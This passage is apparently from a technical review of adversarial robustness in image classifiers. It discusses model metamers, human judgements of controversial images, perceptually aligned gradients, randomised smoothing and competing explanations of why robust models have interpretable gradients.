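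Kriegeskorte concludes in the interview that generative computations are important in human vision. The digit experiment supports this better than the one with photographs. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the hybrid had no significant lead over the robust models, and its overall lead came largely from ordinary photographs. The generative part of the hybrid's training also makes it more robust to attacks, so its advantage over an undefended network with the same architecture might come from robustness. Reznik and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether generative classifiers draw more human-like boundaries between categories on ImageNet.

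### Model metamers

Two pictures can be the same to a model and different to people. In research on colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an image that a model represents almost exactly as it does a natural image. To make and test one, the experimenter takes these steps:

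1. Record the activations, meaning the values that the network computes, at one layer for a photograph.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the noise produces nearly the same activations at that layer.
3. Ask people which of 16 categories the new image belongs to.

A metamer produces the same activations as a photograph at one layer of the network. Later layers receive their input from that layer, so the network must give both images the same label. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should name the same category for both images.

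Adversarial training corrects a model that changes its answer when people see no change. Metamers expose the opposite fault, in which a model keeps its answer when people see something else, as in the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues studied. Correcting the first fault was not certain to correct the second.

For ordinary networks, people's recognition of metamers from the last layers fell almost to chance, which is about 6% with 16 categories. Metamers from all five adversarially trained vision models were significantly more recognisable. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones gave no such benefit. Smoothing an ordinary network's metamers helped less than adversarial training did, so smoother images don't fully explain the gain. But people still recognised the late-layer metamers of every robust model less reliably than natural photographs, even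 with so few categories to choose from.

More robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, including undefended ones, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant (p = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One filtered out fine detail before each step that shrinks the image, and the other began with filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but the first had much more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that something in adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers recognisable.

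They found that other networks could usually recognise one network's metamers when people could, and usually failed when people couldn't. An ordinary network therefore seems insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks respond to, and adversarial training removes some of these quirks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Its metamers from the late layers of single networks were unrecognisable, but images matched to several networks at once could look natural and recognisable.

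How closely a model appears to agree with people depends on how the images are made. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) made images by a search that started from noise, then asked people whether each looked more like the original photograph or the starting noise. With three ImageNet architectures, people chose the photograph 93% to 99.5% of the time for l2-trained versions and 0% to 5% for ordinary ones. This question is easier than naming a category because people can see the original, but they still chose the photograph only 39% of the time for one l2-trained CIFAR-10 network.

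Nanda and colleagues then rewarded the search for natural-looking results, and even an ordinary network's images gained some of the original's colours. When they instead rewarded visible differences from the original, even a robust network's images looked nothing like the photograph, although the network still represented the two almost identically. An unconstrained search is therefore a fair way to compare models, but it can miss a model's worst failures.

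### Four robust ImageNet models

Reznik and colleagues looked for failures in four strong current models, all adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks of 4/255. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). To avoid unrecognisable images, they generated pictures with BigGAN instead of changing pixels directly. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a realistic picture. It can also take a blend of classes, and here they blended the two labels in dispute.

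For each picture, the search adjusted the 128 numbers and the blend to maximise the product of the probability that the first model gave to its target label and the probability that the second gave to a different target. It tried groups of 22 candidates and moved towards the better ones. This method needs no gradients, so it also works on a model whose gradients are misleading.

The labels came from eight classes, including golden retriever, lion, race car and garbage truck, which give 56 ordered pairs of labels. Four models give six pairs of models. Reznik and colleagues kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination of model pair and label pair, for a total of $6\times56\times3=1008$. Eight searches per combination produced 991 of these, and extra searches supplied the rest.

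Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures, with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture. Participants chose between the two target labels and marked their choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels came from competing models. The table shows how each model did on the 504 pictures that targeted it.

| Model | Agreement with people | 95% interval | Confidence-weighted score |
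|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 47.3–55.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 46.7–54.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 45.3–53.3% | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 44.5–52.4% | 0.021 |

By contrast, the majority vote of the other nine people who saw a picture predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, which is the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. Models matched people no more often on clear pictures than on ambiguous ones. They agreed with people 45.3% to 54.5% of the time when all ten people gave the same answer, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when a person felt certain.

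### Why agreement was near 50%

With two labels to choose from, and one model on each side, every answer matches exactly one model. For any pair A and B,

$$\text{agreement}_A+\text{agreement}_B=100\%$$

so the average over the pair is 50% whatever people answer. Each of the four models appeared in three pairs of equal size, so their average must also be about 50%. The four published figures add up to 200.0%. The same constraint applies to the unanimous pictures and the certain answers. Those checks show that the models' errors include pictures that are clear to people, but they could not have raised the average.

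People's answers did not significantly favour either model in any pair, and the most uneven split was 57.9% to 42.1%. This could happen whether the four models were equally close to people or equally far from them. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) warn about this more generally in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, where they treat accuracy on controversial images as a way to compare models, not as an absolute score.

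Reznik and colleagues answer the objection by simulating participants whose preferences followed one of the four models, with enough random variation to match the real noise ceiling. Each model agreed with its simulated participants on 85.5% to 87.9% of answers to its own targeted pictures. Near-chance agreement was therefore not inevitable for any of the models, and the experiment would have revealed a model with human-like boundaries if even one had existed among the four.

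The simulation doesn't show that all four models could have done well, because their scores always total 200%. If one reaches 86%, the other three must average 38%. If all four had human-like decision boundaries, they would rarely disagree confidently about a picture that was clear to people, so such pictures would have been hard to find. The search found them for every pair of models and every pair of labels. This is good evidence that strong robust models make confident errors that people would not share, but the number of pictures doesn't measure how common such errors are, because the pictures came from a search for them.

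The confidence-weighted score avoids the constraint because two models that always disagree can both score above zero, if each is more confident when people agree with it. The score runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to answers when both the person and the model were confident. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L scored significantly above zero, though far below the ceiling, and the two transformers did not. So the convolutional networks' confidence weakly predicted which of their answers people would share.

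### Models outside the disagreement

Pictures that targeted two other models give a fairer measure of how closely a robust model matches people, because average agreement is not forced to 50%. On these pictures, the four models agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. All four were significantly above chance and significantly below the noise ceiling.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. They excluded models closely related to those used to guide the search.

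| Comparison on all 1,008 pictures | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the 17 models with a person | 67.3% |
| One of the 17 models with another | 67.2% |
| One person with another | 81.3% |
| Lower estimate of the noise ceiling | 85.9% |

Guessing alone would give 50% agreement. After a correction for guessing, the models' 67.3% becomes 35% and the noise ceiling becomes 72%, so the models reached about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The 14-point gap between models and people has a 95% interval of 11.9 to 16.0 points. The average model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, which answers the objection that a model may just be like one unusual person.

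The other models, which the images were not designed to fool, agreed with people more often than not, so many of the errors seem to be specific to one model. This is consistent with the evidence from metamers. A model can therefore seem fairly human-like on images made to fool other models but fail on images made to fool it. Individual people may have such weaknesses too, but experimenters can't search a person's brain for them in the same way.

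These percentages apply to unusually difficult pictures. Every one of them had already divided two strong models, and most photographs don't.

### The missing undefended models

All 21 models in the study were robust. Reznik and colleagues therefore show that robustness is not enough to give a model human-like categories, as their title claims, but they can't show that robustness doesn't help. The earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, which included undefended models, suggests that an ordinary ResNet-101 would have agreed with people much less often on the same pictures.

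The study's correlations don't settle this either. Among the 17 extra models, agreement with people was not significantly related to accuracy on unaltered pictures, accuracy under attack or size, with correlations from −0.31 to 0.15. With 17 models, chance alone can produce correlations of up to nearly 0.5 in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The models were also fairly similar, with accuracies under attack between 38.8% and 61.4%. Feather and colleagues also found no significant relationship among robust models, but they found a large difference between robust and undefended ones. Raising a robust model's benchmark score may bring it no closer to people, even if making an undefended model robust brings it much closer.

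A direct test would pair each robust network with an undefended version of the same architecture and repeat the search. If people's answers agreed with one network more often than the other, the difference would measure the benefit of the defence.

### The attack norm and the image generator

All the models were defended against l-infinity attacks of 4/255, and models with other defences might do better. In the digit experiment, the l2 model predicted people's judgements better than the l-infinity one, and Gaziv and colleagues found that l2-trained networks were better at steering what people saw. On CIFAR-10, however, the two types predicted people's judgements equally well. The training also covers only small regions around photographs, and these pictures lie outside them, so the errors don't show that the defences failed.

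BigGAN's influence on the results is harder to judge. It was trained on ImageNet photographs, and the search could only blend the two classes in dispute, so the pictures contain object-like shapes whether or not either model's classification depended on them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had started from noise to avoid this. Feather and colleagues kept such constraints out of their metamers because natural-looking images can hide a model's failures. Reznik and colleagues accepted the drawback so that people would have something to recognise. Classifiers are trained to tell one class of object from another, such as dogs from trucks, rather than objects from noise, so a picture that people can categorise tests their class boundaries more directly.

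A generator can also give one model an advantage. Golan, Guo and colleagues asked 90 people to judge how different the two faces in each computer-generated pair looked, and compared their judgements with the predictions of six networks of the same architecture. No network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others on random faces, but one clearly did on faces designed to make the networks disagree. That network had learned to recover the settings of the program that drew the faces. In Reznik and colleagues' study, BigGAN and the four classifiers had all learned from ImageNet, so no model had such an obvious advantage. Repeating the study with a second generator would show whether the near-even splits between models depend on BigGAN.

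## Whether training for recognisable gradients makes a model robust

Networks trained to have recognisable gradients are harder to attack than ordinary networks, even if they never see an attacked picture during training. We would expect this if interpretability produced robustness, or if the two shared a cause. But the same training can also shorten or smooth the gradient, which makes a network more robust whether or not people can recognise anything in the gradient. Shorter gradients seem to explain only part of the gain. The rest may come from features that people recognise, or merely from features that robust models use.

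### Copying a robust model's gradients

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to match a target saliency map for each picture. They minimised

$$L(x)-\lambda_d\cos\big(J_c(x),I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\|J_c(x)\|_2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $J_c$ is the gradient of the correct class's logit and $I$ is the target map. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the map point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The last term penalises the gradient's length, so this method shortens the gradient by design.

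The target maps came from a network that Noack and colleagues had trained on l2 attacks. They used either its raw gradients or its SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture. They also ran three controls:

- They took the target maps from an undefended network.
- They shuffled all the pixels in the robust network's SmoothGrad maps, which keeps the values but destroys any shape.
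- They used Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the length of the gradients of all ten logits but ignores their direction.

The table shows accuracy under an l-infinity attack with 40 gradient steps, along with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, budget 0.2 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.3% | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 60.6% | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
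| Undefended network's raw maps | 50.2% | 81.4% | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| Undefended network's SmoothGrad maps | 56.0% | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad maps, shuffled | 54.4% | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Robust network's raw maps | 64.0% | 85.4% | 39.9% | 8.2% |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad maps | 66.9% | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| The robust network itself | 73.0% | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

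On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the shuffled maps raised robust accuracy from 0.7% to 29.2%, and the intact maps raised it to 46.6%. About 60% of the gain therefore didn't depend on anything recognisable in the maps. On MNIST, that share was nearly 80%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was only 13%, so the arrangement of the pixels mattered much more against the larger attack.

Gradient length can't explain the remaining gain. Jacobian regularisation produced shorter gradients than map matching, but less robust networks. In another MNIST experiment, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of each map's pixels. The more they shuffled, the shorter the gradients became and the less robust the networks were. They conclude that a network does better if its limited sensitivity is concentrated on features people consider important.

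However, shuffling also removes information about which pixels the robust network responded to. A network that copies the intact map may learn to use the same pixels, which could make it robust even if the map meant nothing to people. Noack and colleagues reply that the SmoothGrad maps, which look more natural than the raw ones, mostly worked better as targets. But SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, which may also make its maps a better guide to the robust network's features. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad maps from an undefended network did no better than shuffled maps from the robust one, so the source of the map mattered more than its smoothness.

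The comparison may also favour the robust network's maps. Noack and colleagues chose $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_m$ using that network's raw maps and reused those values for all the other maps. All their attacks used the gradient, which the training had altered directly. An attack that doesn't use the gradient would have shown whether the training had only made the networks' weaknesses harder to find with gradients, as distillation did.

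A recognisable gradient doesn't guarantee robustness. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 result that one can change an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. This works because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5 and 2, for example, give the same probabilities as logits of 15 and 12. Adding any function $h(x)$ to every logit therefore leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla h(x)$. In principle, a network could match Noack and colleagues' maps this way and be as easy to attack as before. Their networks did become more robust, so training must have changed more than the appearance of the gradients.

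### Targets without an adversarially trained model

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, argue that matching a robust model's gradients can't settle the question, because the method relies on earlier adversarial training. They trained networks on unattacked pictures with the loss

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x z_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

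where $z_t$ is the logit for class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is a direction in which the picture should change to look more like that class. The sum covers every class, and each class has its own target, so adding the same function to all the logits is unlikely to satisfy it. Ganz and colleagues tried four sources for the targets:

- One image: the direction from $x$ to a single training picture of class $t$, chosen arbitrarily.
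- Class mean: the direction from $x$ to the average of all training pictures of class $t$.
- Nearest neighbour: the direction from $x$ to the closest picture in a limited sample from class $t$.
- Diffusion model: a direction calculated with a program that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. At each step, the program estimates how to make a noisy picture more probable, either in general or as a picture of a given class. The target is the difference between these two estimates.

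They tested the networks with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't need gradients. Each cell below gives robust accuracy under l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, then under l-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255 (4/255 for STL). STL is a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training pictures.

| Data and network | Ordinary | Class mean | Diffusion model | Trained on l2 attacks | Trained on l-infinity attacks |
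|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 47.3 / 11.2 | 55.4 / 24.0 | 60.8 / 19.6 | 56.6 / 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.9 / 0.0 | 13.7 / 0.2 | 57.8 / 22.9 | 43.0 / 8.1 | 42.8 / 24.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 19.9 / 2.8 | 29.3 / 8.2 | 30.5 / 8.0 | 26.3 / 14.6 |
| STL, ResNet-18 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 33.7 | 66.0 / 43.5 | 46.0 / 23.3 | 46.3 / 28.3 |

The diffusion targets also raised the robust accuracy of two other kinds of network on CIFAR-10 under l2 attacks, from 0.2% to 42.0% for a VGG-16 and from 0.5% to 36.0% for an MLP-Mixer. The gains were smaller on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with robust accuracy reaching 25.2% under l2 attacks and 5.5% under l-infinity attacks.

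Training models to have aligned gradients made them substantially robust on several datasets and architectures. As with adversarial training, clean accuracy usually fell, for example from 93.6% to 78.6% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each adversarially trained ResNet-18 resisted the type of attack it was trained on better than the network trained with diffusion targets did. Diffusion targets did better on STL, and also with the vision transformer under l2 attacks. Both are difficult cases for adversarial training, which needs a lot of data and works poorly on transformers trained from scratch. Ganz and colleagues also trained the comparison models with the same settings as their own, which may not have been the best for adversarial training. The ResNet-18 trained on l-infinity attacks reached 37.6% robust accuracy, half that of the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's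 comparison.

The diffusion targets helped against some attacks larger than those used in adversarial training. Under l2 attacks with a budget of 1, the ResNet-18 trained with these targets had a robust accuracy of 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for the network trained on l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Combining gradient alignment with adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 2.2 points against the type of attack used in training and by 3.9 to 5.3 points against the other type.

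### How alignment could help without meaning

Better alignment can shorten a gradient, even though the cosine doesn't depend on length and Ganz and colleagues stress that they penalise only direction. Suppose a gradient has a part of length 1 along the target and a part of length 3 at right angles to it, which looks like noise. Its length is about 3.2, and its cosine with the target is 0.32. If training removes the noise, the cosine rises to 1 and the length falls to 1. A small attack of a given l2 size then changes the score by less than a third as much as before. Ganz and colleagues report no gradient lengths and didn't compare their networks with ones whose gradients were equally short but not aligned, so it isn't clear how much shorter gradients contribute to their networks' robustness.

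The simplest targets, which use one fixed picture per class, could also make a network robust regardless of what the pictures show. If the gradient of a class's score always points from $x$ towards the same picture $r$, the score can depend only on the distance between $x$ and $r$. A network that scored every class by the same rule would choose the class with the nearest $r$. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can change each distance by at most 0.5, so the label stays the same if the nearest $r$ is closer than the next by more than 1. This holds even if every $r$ is random static. Real networks match the targets only roughly, but training with a single arbitrary picture per class still gave the ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 46.6% under l2 attacks on CIFAR-10. An experimenter could test whether the pictures' meaning matters by replacing them with static and measuring how much of the gain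 remained.

The diffusion targets have a different problem. If $x_s$ is the picture with noise added, the target is

$$\nabla\log p(t\mid x_s)=\nabla\log p(x_s\mid t)-\nabla\log p(x_s)$$

which is the gradient of an ideal classifier for noisy pictures. Such a classifier has to rely on patterns that survive noise. Ganz and colleagues avoided adversarially trained models, but their best targets may still pass on the robustness of a classifier that can cope with noise.

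### Penalties that contain no target class

Penalising the length of a model's gradient during training can produce both robustness and recognisable gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* used such a penalty to make a Swin Transformer nearly as robust as adversarial training would. The model's gradients closely resembled the input photographs and the gradients of an adversarially trained network, although the penalty did not specify how they should look.

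The length penalty works much better in some networks than in others. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU, an activation function with a corner at zero, it barely raised robust accuracy and sharply lowered clean accuracy. With a smooth activation function instead, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. Noack and colleagues used ReLU networks, so their Jacobian regularisation may have been a weaker control than a length penalty could be in other networks.

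*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* also reports that training a network's gradients to concentrate on the edges in a photograph makes the network significantly more robust, without explicitly penalising the gradients' length. This is evidence that the gradient's shape affects robustness. But the background has edges too, so a gradient that follows the edges may be recognisable as the photograph without showing what distinguishes one class from another.

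*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) cleans up saliency maps without using target maps. The method repeatedly hides the parts of the input with small gradients and trains the network to give similar outputs with and without them. *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that this makes networks more resistant to attacks, contrary to earlier findings. But the method directly trains the network to keep its output stable when the input changes, which could make it more robust regardless of how its maps look. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead improved robustness by using saliency maps during training or, where a dataset provides them, boxes and outlines that mark the object. Using boxes drawn by people would avoid the need for a robust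 model to supply the targets.

### Recognisable gradients in weakly robust models

Ganz and colleagues' own experiments contain a possible counterexample to the claim that recognisable gradients are enough to make a model robust. They judged by eye that their three simpler kinds of target had improved the vision transformer's gradients, but the model's robust accuracy was only 14% to 15% under l2 attacks and close to zero under l-infinity attacks.

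Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, looked for such cases by training networks on very small l-infinity attacks. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks with a ten-step gradient attack:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
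| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Aggarwal and colleagues found that the gradients of all four adversarially trained networks matched the pictures well, while the undefended network's looked noisy. When they attacked the trained networks with a budget of 32/255, a cat often came to look like a dog, and a frog like a deer. A network can therefore have recognisable gradients and still fail on more than 95% of pictures at the standard budget of 8/255.

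But that network has some robustness. Against attacks of 4/255, four times its training budget, it was right about a third of the time, while the undefended network was almost always wrong. Stronger attacks than the ten-step one would probably lower these figures. The experiment suggests that a little robustness is enough to make gradients recognisable, and that further training on attacks raises robustness much more than it improves the gradients' appearance. This may be because recognisable gradients need robustness only to changes that make pictures look unnatural, an explanation that *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) develops.

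These judgements of the gradients all rest on example pictures that no independent subjects rated. The guide network that Gaziv and colleagues trained at an l2 budget of 1 was poor at steering what human subjects saw. Small training budgets may therefore improve a network's gradients more than its errors.

Aggarwal and colleagues also used ResNet-50s to find birds in photographs. The boxes they got from an undefended network matched the birds in 60.4% of photographs. This rose to 77.9% for the network with the smallest of three training budgets, but only to 69.9% for the most robust network, which had the largest budget.

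### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training isn't necessary for recognisable gradients either. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in models that use randomised smoothing. This defence adds random noise to a picture many times and averages the network's outputs:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

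Here $f$ is the original network, $\eta$ is the noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Averaging limits how quickly the output can change. If the two most probable classes have smoothed probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, no change shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

in the l2 norm can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.05$, this distance is about 0.73. In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

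Kaur and colleagues attacked a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an l2 budget of 40. The altered pictures took on visible features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. The same attack on an undefended network produced nothing recognisable. The attack tended to produce one object when the defence used more noise, and parts of the object scattered across the picture when it used less. Training the original network on attacks as well made little difference to how the pictures looked.

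These models show that recognisable gradients can be produced without the attacks used in adversarial training. Because the models are robust, they don't show that such gradients can exist without robustness. The smoothed model's gradient is the average of the original network's gradients at nearby noisy pictures, much like a SmoothGrad map. Here the averaged model is the one that classifies the pictures, so Ross and Doshi-Velez's objection that averaging can hide a network's real sensitivity doesn't apply.

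### Human-like models and robustness

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2026) tests whether more human-like models are harder to attack by comparing 144 existing ImageNet models. It scores them on 105 tests from Brain-Score, a collection that compares models with brain recordings and human behaviour and also includes ordinary image-recognition tasks. It measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack at three l-infinity budgets. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in robust accuracy that each average score explains.

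| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Image-recognition tasks | 0.194 | 0.074 | 0.023 |

The average scores are weak predictors, and at 1/255 none of the three relationships is statistically significant, but Hoak and colleagues call some individual tests strong predictors. At the largest budget, the best predictor among the brain tests was how closely a model matched the responses of V2, an early visual area, to natural textures. Among the image-recognition tasks, the best predictors measured whether a model classified objects by shape when shape and texture disagreed. At the smallest budget, robust models also tended to have about as much trouble as people with distorted silhouettes.

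"Strong" seems too generous, though. Hoak and colleagues show the individual rank correlations only as colours, on a scale from −0.4 to 0.4. If no correlation falls outside that range, each test explains at most about 16% of the variation in rank. With 144 models, a correlation of about 0.16 is statistically significant at the 5% level. They calculated 315 correlations, so about 16 would be significant by chance if there were no real relationships.

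A small group of adversarially trained models might also explain some of the correlations. When Hoak and colleagues mapped all the models by their test scores, the robust models formed a tight cluster, but the researchers don't say how many models had adversarial training or repeat the analysis without those models. If so, human-like responses to texture could be a result of adversarial training rather than a cause of robustness.

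Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out all seven models whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack couldn't run properly on them. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated how robust these models were.

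## Proposed common causes of robustness and interpretability

There are four main explanations of why robust models tend to have recognisable gradients. Robust training may stop a model from using patterns that people don't use, make it ignore changes that lead away from realistic pictures, smooth its scores, or reduce the overlap between the features it stores. Each explanation has some experimental support, and more than one may be right. Only the explanation about realistic pictures gives a reason to expect robust models to make human-like errors when images are changed by much more than the training budget allows.

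### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models are easy to attack because photographs contain patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

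$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A feature is fragile if it helps predict the label but stops being reliable when an adversary slightly changes the input. A model trained in the ordinary way uses fragile features because they improve accuracy, while adversarial training discourages the model from relying on them, as in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial dataset.

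The best evidence comes from an experiment with labels that look wrong to people:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Attack an ordinary network with a small budget until it labels the picture "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Change the picture's label to "cat", and treat the rest of the training set in the same way.
4. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

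Ilyas and colleagues either chose each target at random or gave every picture in a class the same target. The table shows the new networks' accuracy.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet with merged classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results with fixed targets are the most convincing. A network that learned from the visible dogs in those pictures would label real dogs as cats, and would score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned much from the perturbations. With random targets, the attack might also have added faint traces of the target's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in a published reply and found that it could produce only a little accuracy.

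Ilyas and colleagues also made training pictures that mostly contained the features a robust network uses. For each original training picture, they took an unrelated picture and changed it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it had to the original. A new network trained normally on these pictures was accurate and fairly robust. When they used an undefended network to make the pictures, the new network was accurate but barely robust. The training data alone can therefore make a network robust, although a robust network had to select the features first.

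The same idea can explain clearer gradients. Suppose pictures have two independent pixels. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of only 0.001. The best linear classifier weights each pixel by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100. Its gradient is almost entirely about the second pixel, although the two classes differ much more in the first. In the simplified model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, training on l2 attacks replaces each variance $v$ with

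$$\frac v2+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac v\lambda+\frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ is smaller for stronger attacks. With $\lambda=1$, the weights become 0.38 and 0.10. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class averages shrinks from 84° to 9°.

Not every adversarial example uses predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built some that don't, and that a network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the invisible patterns are. It argues that if they are as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them.

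The strongest objection to this explanation of interpretability is that fragile features may not be alien to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This would fit the recognisable shapes that Menn and colleagues found by averaging perturbations from undefended networks. Robust training might then change only how much of an object the model uses, since the model would already use parts that people recognise.

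If Ilyas and colleagues are right, people should more often notice the changes that make a robust model err, but they may not recognise the target. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that models will be both robust and interpretable only if training explicitly includes human assumptions.

### Changes that lead away from realistic pictures

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju treat realistic pictures as points on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small step along the surface might give a dog slightly longer ears, while a step at right angles to it makes the picture less realistic.

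They measure how much of a model's response to random noise $u$ comes from the part of the noise that leads off the manifold:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

They prove that, for very small noise, $\rho$ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold component. Suppose pictures have two pixels, realistic pictures all lie along the horizontal axis, and the gradient is $(3,1)$. The vertical component is then the off-manifold one, and its share of the squared length is $1/(9+1)$, or 10%. If both directions receive equal amounts of noise, the variance of the output is proportional to $9+1$, and the vertical noise contributes 10% of it.

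According to the theorem, a model is insensitive to unrealistic changes exactly when its gradient points along realistic ones. This doesn't explain why robust models would have such gradients, since a gradient penalty penalizes sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues suggest, with an argument but no proof, that the training pictures are the reason. A model has to respond to some realistic changes to distinguish the classes, so making it less sensitive to them reduces its accuracy, while making it less sensitive to unrealistic changes does not.

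They then compare robust models with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier anyone could build with full knowledge of how probable each picture is in each class. If all classes are equally common, it gives class $i$ the probability

$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid i)}{\sum_j p(x\mid j)}$$

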